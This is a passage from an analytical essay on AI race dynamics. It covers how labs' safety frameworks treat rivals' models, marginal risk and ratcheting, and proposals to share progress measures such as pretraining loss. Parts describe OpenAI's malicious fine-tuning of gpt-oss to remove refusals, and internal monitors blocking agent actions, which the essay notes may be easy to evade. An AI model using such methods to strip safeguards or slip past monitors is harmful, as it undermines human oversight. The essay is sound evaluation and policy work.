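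Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that honest Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race. They may be right, but the United States kept building missiles after it learned it was ahead, and had more than 1,000 by 1965. Accurate public information can also start a race. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States gave its delayed satellite programme new priority and launched a satellite four months later. Belfield and Ruhl (2022), in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, argue more broadly that mistaken fears about rivals have led the United States to rush military technologies it didn't necessarily need.

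### What this means for published scores

Publishing a launch table changes much less than the switch from private to public knowledge in these race models, because labs can already test one another's released AI models. Leaving rivals out of a table mainly hides the comparison from customers and the public, who don't decide how much safety to give up. A public ranking could still put pressure on a lab through its investors and staff, an effect that none of the race models includes.

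The scores also leave out unreleased models, and the important secrets are about those models. If OpenAI trusted its first place on the ECI while Anthropic was holding back Mythos, it overestimated its position, which is the safer mistake. Public tests probably err more often in the dangerous direction, by making a leading lab think its rivals are closer than they are. A saturated benchmark makes unequal models look level, and open-weight models look closer to the frontier on public benchmarks than on private ones. Better private tests would help to correct this, but omitting rivals from a table wouldn't.

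The current race doesn't look very decisive. Models rarely stay at the top of the ECI for long, and several labs sell their models at the same time. Going by Emery-Xu and colleagues' results, disclosure should therefore usually make the race safer. That could change if labs come to believe that the first to automate AI research will gain a permanent lead. AI agents already do part of that research, so the possibility of a decisive race deserves more weight now than it did in 2023.

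Most of these models also have only two players, and the number of labs may matter more than what they know about one another. Under the 2013 formulas with e = 1 and µ = 1, the chance of disaster is 67% for two teams and 83% for five, whether or not the teams know each other's capabilities. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) similarly finds that when an industry's resources are divided among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and a smaller share to safety.

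Another unrealistic assumption is that a team with full information can work out how careful its rival is. Real labs see far more of one another's capabilities than of their precautions. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, companies scored only 32% for disclosing their models' risks, less than for disclosing capabilities. If labs copy unsafe behaviour, as the players in the experiment seemed to, a lab that can't see its rivals' precautions may assume they are weak and cut its own.

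Labs could publish more about their precautions without revealing who is ahead. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that such disclosure might lead developers to improve their practices to be seen as "best in class". It also warns that too much detail could expose a lab's working methods to rivals or help someone get around its safeguards.

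## Safety rules that depend on what rivals have built

Some labs have safety frameworks that allow weaker safeguards, or require stronger ones, depending on what other developers have built and how well they guard it. A safety team at such a lab has to find out about its rivals' models and safeguards to apply its own rules. It also needs this information to judge marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond what available models already make possible, and to estimate how long a dangerous capability will stay scarce.

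### What one more model adds

Marginal risk is the difference between two situations:

marginal risk = risk if the lab releases the model − risk if it doesn't.

The second term depends on what else people can use. If anyone can already download a model that breaks into a common kind of server, another model with the same skill may add little risk. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) list several baselines a lab could use: what people can do unaided, the world at some past date, the lab's own previous model, or a rival's model. They think marginal risk is generally a sensible measure but have doubts about using a rival's model as the baseline. They point out that an airline would struggle to persuade a regulator that it could cut its safety measures because a competitor had caused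 more deaths.

The case for using a rival's model as the baseline assumes that people who want to do harm would otherwise use that model. Suppose 100 people a year want AI's help with a crime, and each has a 2% chance of success with an unguarded model and none with a guarded one. A rival has released an unguarded model. If all 100 know about it and can use it, we should expect two successful crimes a year, and a second lab that removes its safeguards adds none. But if only 60 would use the rival's model, and the other 40 would try only the second lab's better-known one, removing the safeguards raises the expected number from 1.2 to 2. That is an increase of two-thirds, even though the two models are equally capable.

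Williams and colleagues doubt that criminals always know which model is the least guarded, or can always switch to it easily. They also think that two unguarded models are probably more useful to criminals than one, because their strengths differ. The argument is weaker still for accidents, since the harm from bad health advice, for example, grows with the number of people who receive it. A second model also adds to the risk that a model escapes its developer's control. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%.

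The lab also has to judge correctly whether its rival's model has crossed a danger threshold, whether the rival's safeguards match its own, and whether weakening its own safeguards would leave the total risk about the same. Labs find it hard to tell whether even their own models have crossed a threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them. Comparing safeguards is harder, because a lab that buys access to a rival's model can see it refuse a request but can't see most of the monitoring behind it.

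Errors in testing have different consequences here than in marketing. A careless test usually underrates a rival's model, which makes the lab's own model seem to add more danger and so encourages caution. Copying a rival's advertised score is riskier, because an exaggerated score would make the lab's own model look harmless by comparison. Underestimating the rival's safeguards is risky for the same reason, and a lab under commercial pressure has a motive to do it.

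### The clauses in the frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most detailed clause about rivals. It defines "High" and "Critical" levels of dangerous capability in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too. If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share evidence that they are.

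Critics objected to the clause when it appeared (Fortune, 2025), but its conditions are fairly demanding. OpenAI also takes rivals into account in a less noticeable way. Whenever its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other developers' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The conditions above don't apply to that step, but OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, so a careful reader might notice that a rival's model had affected the decision.

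Anthropic's rules have changed more. Its Responsible Scaling Policy used to imply that the company would pause development if it couldn't keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. But a footnote allowed exceptions, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The 2023 version covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the footnote to say that it might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent measures. The promise to pause was therefore weaker than many people believed, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

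The revision of February 2026 dropped the implied pause altogether. Semafor quotes an executive's explanation to TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but changed the starting point for future ones. Before, it started from strong safeguards and could relax them if rivals had weaker ones. Now it starts from a lower level and commits to stronger ones only in certain situations. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), lists three:

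- Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one. It will then delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It will then match or exceed those rivals' overall level of caution, and delay if it has to.
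- A rival has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. It will then make a significant effort to match the safeguard, but it won't necessarily delay anything.

"Highly capable" is a high bar. It requires either that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and looks likely to accelerate further. METR found that progress on Anthropic's internal capability index has nearly doubled in speed, which suggests that the company may not be far from the second condition.

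The two labs' rules have opposite effects when a lab knows little about its rivals. OpenAI keeps its safeguards unchanged if it can't confirm that a rival has behaved recklessly, whereas Anthropic's first two commitments don't apply unless it can establish what its rivals have, so it may continue, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. Labs usually lack this evidence because the relevant models are often unreleased. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* described an internal Anthropic model that the company had no plans to release. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says the model scored 62.8% on a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. A rival that tested only Anthropic's public models would have missed this improvement.

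Anthropic's disclosure rules are stronger, and come closest among these frameworks to requiring a public comparison with rivals. If Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because its own contribution to that risk is small, its public Risk Report must set out how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals' and how the comparison affected the decision. If that argument plays a major role, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide. Anthropic may redact the published version.

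Anthropic still promises to maintain its current protections against biological and chemical misuse whatever its rivals do, so Mowshowitz goes too far in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* when he reads the new rules as a commitment to safety only while Anthropic is in the lead, "unless they change their minds again". Williams and Freund also disliked the revision at first, then came to think that an honest statement of limits was better than a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. They may be right, but they acknowledge that something was lost. An actual pause would have been a credible warning because of what Anthropic would have given up, and a report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending a release won't get the same reaction.

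Google DeepMind's clause is narrower. In February 2025 the company wrote that its adoption of safety protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. By September it had removed that line, but it may still lower the recommended security for a model that isn't meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. This is probably the soundest argument for relaxing a precaution because of a rival, at least when the rival's model is open-weight. A thief gains little by stealing a model's weights if anyone can download an equally capable model.

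Under Meta's framework of February 2025, a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario wouldn't occur without "this particular model". Taken literally, this means a model that could help cause a catastrophe would stay below the threshold as long as some other available model could do the same. Williams and colleagues couldn't tell how Meta applies this in practice. Microsoft and Amazon also compare their models with tools that are already available, which might include rivals' models.

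The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, has a provision for a "similarly safe or safer model". If a developer's new model is no riskier than a reference model, the developer can skip the independent outside evaluation it would otherwise need. The reference model must have gone through the code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code came out in July 2025. The developer must also know the reference model's design, capabilities and safeguards well, which in practice mostly limits developers to their own earlier models and perhaps some open-weight ones. Unlike OpenAI's clause, which takes effect when a rival has been careless, this provision depends on a model that already counts as acceptable. Williams and colleagues add that the code seems to let developers compare themselves with open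 models when deciding how well to protect their weights from theft, but is less clear about other safeguards.

| Rule | What the lab must know | Who decides | What it must disclose | If it can't find out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | That a rival's dangerous system lacks comparable safeguards | Company leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | The adjustment, and evidence that its own safeguards are still stronger | Safeguards stay as they are |
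| Anthropic (July 2026) | Whether rivals have highly capable models, and how well they contain the risk | Chief executive and policy officer, plus the board and trust if marginal risk plays a major role | How it compares with rivals, if it relies on marginal risk | Stronger safeguards stay optional |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Whether equally capable public models have weaker security | Internal governance bodies | Nothing specific to this clause | Recommended security stays |
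| Meta (February 2025) | Whether the harm could happen without its model | Company leadership | Nothing specific to this clause | Unclear |
| EU code (July 2025) | That its model is no riskier than a reference model it knows well | The developer, under the supervision of the EU's AI Office | Its justification, to the AI Office | It needs the outside evaluation |

### How OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss

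In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. A developer can't take back an open-weight model after releasing it, and anyone with the skill can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. OpenAI would therefore have learned little about the worst that could happen by testing only the version it planned to release.

OpenAI's researchers instead trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as a capable attacker might, a method they called malicious fine-tuning. They taught it to comply with requests it would normally refuse. To make it as dangerous as possible in biology, they gave it a web browser and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats. For cybersecurity, they trained it as an agent on capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems. They then compared the results with those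 of OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already placed below the High level in both areas, and of open-weight models from Chinese developers, including DeepSeek.

Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, and the Safety Advisory Group concluded that it had not reached the High level in either area. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model came close to matching gpt-oss. OpenAI inferred that releasing it would at most slightly increase what open-weight models could do in biology, and released it.

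The comparison with open-weight models was cautious, because OpenAI tested those models without the malicious training it gave gpt-oss. With the same training, they would probably have scored higher, and gpt-oss would have added even less to what they could already do. The estimate of gpt-oss's own ability is less cautious, because attackers may later find better methods than OpenAI's team did. OpenAI's framework treats any single attempt at elicitation as a lower bound. Outside experts who reviewed the method made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11 of them.

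OpenAI could have justified this release without mentioning any rival, since the model stayed below a threshold that doesn't depend on rivals. A harder case would be an open-weight model that reached the High level after a rival's model had. The developer would then have only the marginal argument to justify the release.

### Each release raises the baseline

Once gpt-oss was released, the next developer could compare its own model with it. The main objection to marginal risk, often called ratcheting, is that if every developer is allowed to add a little to the existing danger, the total can grow without limit while each release looks acceptable.

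Suppose each release increases the risk by 5% over the most dangerous model available. After 14 releases, the risk has nearly doubled (1.05¹⁴ ≈ 1.98). At one release every seven weeks, about the median time a model has led the ECI, that takes less than two years. Each developer could truthfully report that its release had added only 5%. Williams and colleagues compare this to a frog that doesn't notice its water heating up. They also describe a faster version, in which one careless developer drops its safeguards and the others lower theirs to keep up.

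A lab can prevent some of this by fixing the baseline at a past date, so that later releases can't change it. OpenAI's High threshold for biology is based on how much a model helps a novice create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons uses as its baseline a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company complies with Californian and EU law, keeps the 2021 comparison.

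A threshold can also depend only on what the model itself can do. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity covers a model that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how the company could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra and paused whatever internal work with the model did not yet meet its stricter security rules. OpenAI announced this the day after it reached that conclusion. A rule that required it to investigate its rivals first would have taken much longer to apply.

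But these thresholds only determine whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI's clause about rivals concerns how strong the safeguards must then be, so safeguards can still ratchet down. The condition that OpenAI stay more protective than the other developer limits this a little. Two labs with the same condition couldn't keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other, because each would have to stay more protective than the other. A third lab with no such rule could still lead both to weaken their safeguards to just above its own level.

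Comparing models with human experts is another way to keep the baseline fixed. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capability, developed with 23 experts from government, academia, AI companies and elsewhere. Under the standard, developers should report how human experts did on the same test, or explain why they can't and offer another comparison. They should also state in advance, as far as possible, which results would show that a model is or isn't dangerous. Otherwise a developer could see the score and then pick whichever baseline makes the model look harmless.

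*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) shows how much difference a human baseline can make. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with other Gemini models and showed a modest improvement on each of six tests. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. One of these comparisons is unfair to the experts, because they had to find every correct answer on a virology test while Gemini had to pick only one. Overall, the comparison with experts is still far more worrying than the one in Google DeepMind's report.

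A developer that relies on the easier version of the same virology test can underestimate how much a new model adds. OpenAI reported 59% for both o1 and o3 on that version, but the test's makers measured 35% for o1 and 44% for o3 on the harder one.

Human baselines stop being useful once every new model beats the experts. Fixed dates also have a drawback, because a comparison with 2021 may eventually make a lab spend heavily on preventing something that anyone can already do with a free model. Defenders of marginal risk are right that such spending may protect nobody. A lab could address both problems by publishing two figures: what its model adds to the models available today, and what it adds to those of a fixed year. The first would help the lab decide where safeguards still do some good, and the second would show how far total risk had risen. Anthropic's policy does part of this by requiring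 the company to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model's share of the total is small.

### Using a lead while it lasts

A lab that reaches a dangerous capability first has some time before a less careful developer matches it. In cybersecurity, it can use that time to find and fix software flaws before attackers have a model that can find them. Anthropic gave defenders this head start with its limited release of Claude Mythos, called Project Glasswing according to the third-party wiki jc-aiwiki. OpenAI announced a similar aim for Astra.

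How much good this does depends on how the lead compares with the time that repairs take. If a model finds 1,000 serious flaws and software makers fix half of the remaining ones every h months, the number left after a lead of L months is

1,000 × 2^(−L/h).

If the repair time h is two months, a lead of 6.5 months leaves about 105 flaws unfixed and a lead of 13.5 months leaves about nine. If h is six months, the same leads leave about 470 and 210. Halving h reduces the number of unfixed flaws as much as doubling the lead does, and a lab may find it easier to help software makers than to hold back a rival. The formula underestimates how long the last few flaws persist, since some people never install updates.

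Those two leads correspond to an estimate that ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, published in December 2026. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese labs were six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. Following includes distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), copying published techniques, buying training materials after their price has fallen, and stealing secrets.

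The first figure comes mainly from Epoch AI, which finds that Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average. The second adds the time Chinese labs gain by following. ChinaTalk bases that addition on work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, which starts from computing power. The top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs, and by past experience this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation wins back about 6.5 of those months, which would leave a gap of 6.5 months, close to the one Epoch observes. The agreement is encouraging, but the distillation estimate rests on limited evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1.

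The true gaps may be larger. ChinaTalk's author thinks that American labs hold finished models back for longer than Chinese labs do, which would add about two months to the American lead, and that Chinese labs also gain something from other ways of following besides distillation. Adding only the two months would put Chinese labs about nine months behind now, and 15 or 16 months behind if they couldn't follow.

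If this account is right, a lab that delays a release by six months loses less than six months of its lead over its followers, because they also go six months without new outputs to learn from. ChinaTalk therefore expects that longer delays would roughly preserve the American lead and might even widen it. Anthropic wouldn't get the same benefit against OpenAI, which depends much less on copying Anthropic's models. A lab that delays could therefore give defenders more time before open-weight models catch up, but still lose its place among the leading American companies.

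ChinaTalk is less optimistic about limits on the computing power that American labs may use. It expects such limits to take away part of the labs' lead, but probably not all of it. IFP's figures allow a rough check. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power gives a 13-month lead and each doubling contributes equally, halving American computing power would shorten that lead by 3.25 months, to 9.75. If distillation still let rivals make up 6.5 months, about three would remain.

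Labs have recently made distillation harder by hiding their models' full reasoning and trying to detect customers who are harvesting it. Anthropic reports early evidence that this has cut the amount of data taken by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around the protections. Coding skills will be especially hard to protect, because a customer can still see the commands an agent runs and the code it writes, and can test whether the code works. Since the same skills help an attacker break into software, a lab shouldn't plan on having 13 months to fix flaws.

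The safest assumption about a lab's lead depends on what the lab is deciding. When it schedules repairs, it should assume the lead is short, because defenders who finish late may face attackers with the same model, and they lose little by finishing early. But when it decides how carefully to test its next model, underestimating its lead is the more dangerous mistake, as in the race models. Anthropic's policy is vulnerable to this mistake because its commitment to delay a highly capable model while it leads lasts only until it no longer believes the lead is significant. If it underestimated its lead, the commitment would end too soon.

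## Internal measures of progress and the proposal to share them

A lab estimating its lead has to account for its rivals' unreleased models, which outsiders can't test without the developer's permission. For years labs mostly kept their internal measures of progress private, but during 2026 some began to publish a few. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using one such measure, pretraining loss, to help set common limits on frontier development until safety work catches up.

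### Looking for a change of pace

Anthropic tracks its own progress on the AECI, its internal version of the ECI. The company built it with Epoch AI's software and added private tests. The index covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's. Few results connect Epoch's data with Anthropic's, so an AECI score doesn't mean the same thing as one Epoch publishes. Like the public ECI, the index can score models tested on different benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic can therefore place an unreleased model on the same scale as much older ones.

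The AECI scores of Anthropic's models rose by about 13.6 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic extended that trend and measured how far later models were from it. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend, which is about five months of progress at the old rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 1.0 point above it, which is less than a month of progress.

One high score can mean that a lab made a single jump or that its progress has sped up. After a single jump, later models would stay about the same distance above the old trend line, whereas with faster progress the distance would keep growing. Opus 4.7 doesn't settle the question, because it wasn't Anthropic's most capable model. METR's later estimate, that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, supports faster progress. If the earlier rate was 13.6 points a year, the new one is about 26, which would put a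 model on the new trend 4 points above the old line in February 2026 and 6 points above it in April. Mythos fits the new trend well, but METR's estimate presumably includes Mythos, so the fit isn't independent evidence.

Anthropic attributed the jump to human research, and the timing supports this, because its researchers had only weaker models to help them build Mythos. The same reasoning is less reassuring for later models, whose developers could use Mythos.

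More staff, more computers, one very good idea or help from AI could all make scores rise faster, and the trend alone can't show which of them did. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the top score on the public ECI began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. AI agents were doing very little of the labs' research then. Since progress nearly doubled in speed without much help from AI, a second doubling isn't proof that AI is now improving itself.

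### How much of the research AI does

Labs therefore also measure AI's contribution to the work directly. OpenAI, for example, estimates that its agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, up from 23% in March. This figure depends on which tasks researchers give the agents. The increase understates the agents' improvement if researchers have been giving them harder tasks over time, and overstates it if researchers have learned which tasks to keep for themselves.

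Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in the middle of the year, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March, the company asked 130 research staff to compare their output using Mythos Preview with what they would produce without any AI. The median estimate was about four times as much, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

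In one test it reports, Claude rewrites the code that trains a small model so that the code runs faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a speedup of 4 times.

The results of an outside test were much less impressive. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI agent and a human get the same improvement for the same money. The agent is cheaper only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, which used a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took a person about 16 hours and cost roughly $2,500. With up to $10,000 to spend on each run,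 Claude Opus 4.8 improved the time by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%. The six models tested had horizons ranging from $0 to $3,300.

The two results are compatible because Anthropic's starting code left much more room for improvement than METR's, which experts had been refining for almost two years. Much of the work at a frontier lab is probably closer to METR's case, since the lab's engineers have already reworked their code many times.

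Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement at 129 moments when one of its researchers had followed an unproductive direction. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. With 129 cases, that increase is only about twice its standard error. The test also used only cases where the researcher had gone wrong, so 64% doesn't mean that Mythos usually has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

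In September, Anthropic proposed measures that every lab could publish, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for labs to slow down together. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI systems do, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power.

For the first of these, Anthropic uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement (AL0) to full autonomy (AL5). At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development had reached AL4 by August, up from less than 1% in February. No area had reached AL5.

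This share doesn't convert easily into speed. Suppose the 26% is a share of working time, each step has to wait for the one before, and AI does its 26% instantly. The project would then run only 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as fast, because people would still do the rest at their old pace. But AI also speeds up work that humans lead, which a count of AL4 tasks leaves out. METR, which examined Anthropic from the inside, concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell how much of the speedup came from AI.

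About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform in August. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in the month. A slower system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a human. These figures don't measure how much the monitors miss. A low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor is easy to get past.

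In one week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company considers this a conservative estimate and says some safety research needs people more than computers. Anthropic also acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measures and that it relies partly on AI to assess AI's work. Without a standard method, if OpenAI announced that its agents led 35% of its research, the figure would not show that it was ahead of Anthropic.

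### What pretraining loss measures

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a measure that looks easier to share. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its pretraining consists of predicting each token from the ones before it. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next, its average loss over N tokens is

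L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ.

This is the log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss. Perplexity is e^L, and e^(−L) is the probability the model typically gives to the right token (strictly, the geometric mean). The conversions below are for the values in OpenAI's post and assume natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
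| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Middle of the range where Pachocki expects new abilities | 0.69 | 1.99 | 50% |

These small steps add up over a long text. A fall of 0.23 per token, the difference between GPT-3.5 and the mathematics model, makes the correct version of a 100-token passage about ten billion times as probable.

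OpenAI tests its models on a fixed sample of its internal code, which the models haven't trained on. The company has relied on this test for some time. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, quotes one of them calling the codebase, which "we know is not out there", a very good held-out test. The test avoids the leaks that spoil public benchmarks, but it is narrow. Pachocki concedes that code is a poor guide to the general ability of older models such as GPT-2.

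### Tokens, bytes and bits

Labs divide text into tokens differently, and this makes losses per token misleading. Suppose one lab's tokens average 4 bytes and its model has a loss of 0.8. Another lab's tokens average 5 bytes and its model has a loss of 1.0. The second model looks much worse. But each of its predictions covers a quarter more text, and on the same file the two models are equally good:

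0.8 / 4 = 1.0 / 5 = 0.2 per byte.

The false gap of 0.2 is nearly as large as all of OpenAI's progress from GPT-3.5 to the mathematics model. The remedy is to report bits per byte,

bits per byte = L / (b ln 2),

where b is the average number of bytes in a token. Both models above score 0.29. The unit also explains why Pachocki calls a language model a compressor. Software can use a model's predictions to store a text in about as many bits as the model's total loss, so at 0.29 bits per byte a one-megabyte file would shrink to about 36 kilobytes.

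With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft avoided the problem by running its MAI-2 Base model on the same test with the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). The model got 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, said this was in the same range as the result for the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. He also called Microsoft's access to the test a special case, and said that other labs might need to use bits per byte and different test data.

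The tokenizer may even affect OpenAI's own curve. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* mentions a concern that OpenAI might not have corrected the figures for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape was an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this but thought it possible, since OpenAI admits the test contains little data. Publishing the same curve in bits per byte, on a larger sample, would remove most of the doubt.

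### The proposal for common limits

Pachocki wants frontier developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until they reach definite milestones in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having a second system read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he warned fundamental advances in pretraining could arrive in an "avalanche" from 2027, with AI helping to find them. The loss on OpenAI's models had already fallen steeply in 2026, though the company attributed this mainly to long-term research and investment.

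Loss doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, so researchers can use it to track models from GPT-3.5 onwards. They can also predict it from smaller experiments before a large run finishes. A lab could therefore see that a planned model would cross a limit and change the plan, whereas it can get a benchmark score only once the model exists.

A limit on loss also captures progress that a limit on computing power would miss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. A cap at that level would not have restricted them. Better algorithms lower a model's loss even if computing power stays the same, so a limit on loss would account for those improvements.

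The limit is harder to set, because even the best possible model couldn't predict every token with certainty, and nobody knows how low the loss can go. Suppose the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's test is 0.6. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would then remove 38% of the loss that could still be removed. If the lowest possible loss is 0.3, the same step removes only 13%. Pachocki lists this among the measure's weaknesses, and warns that progress will seem to slow near the limit even if small improvements there mean large gains in intelligence.

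His main reason for acting soon is that, at a loss of 0.76, OpenAI's models began solving problems that mathematicians had been stuck on for years. He thinks deep learning research could change as suddenly. But he says nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. A limit at 0.70 would therefore be a reasonable place to pause and assess the situation, though there's no known danger at exactly that number.

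### Kaplan's objection

Anthropic replied within two weeks. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but argued that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Anthropic measures loss on its own data in its own units, so readers can compare the shape of its curve with OpenAI's but not the height. The exchange therefore showed little about which company is ahead.

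Kaplan tested the idea of a limit on OpenAI's older models, using OpenAI's published losses and Anthropic's AECI scores.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the AECI. No loss limit could have stopped o3 without also stopping GPT-4.5. From GPT-4o to o3, the AECI rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. At 13.6 points a year, that is about 19 months of progress that a loss limit wouldn't have restricted. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but their AECI scores were 130, 133 and 140.

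Most of these gains came from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound. A very low loss is therefore a good reason to expect a capable model, but a model with a high loss may also be capable.

His figures show that a limit on loss alone would not work, but Pachocki had asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and had pointed out that chain-of-thought reasoning improves a model without lowering its loss. The examples also come from an unusual period. As Mowshowitz notes, OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, except in the larger GPT-4.5. Loss couldn't have explained progress in years when it barely changed. It has fallen a lot since GPT-5.3, and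 OpenAI made its mathematical breakthroughs while it was falling. That is some evidence for Pachocki's view, but reinforcement learning and much else were improving at the same time, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the lower loss contributed.

### How labs might respond to a limit

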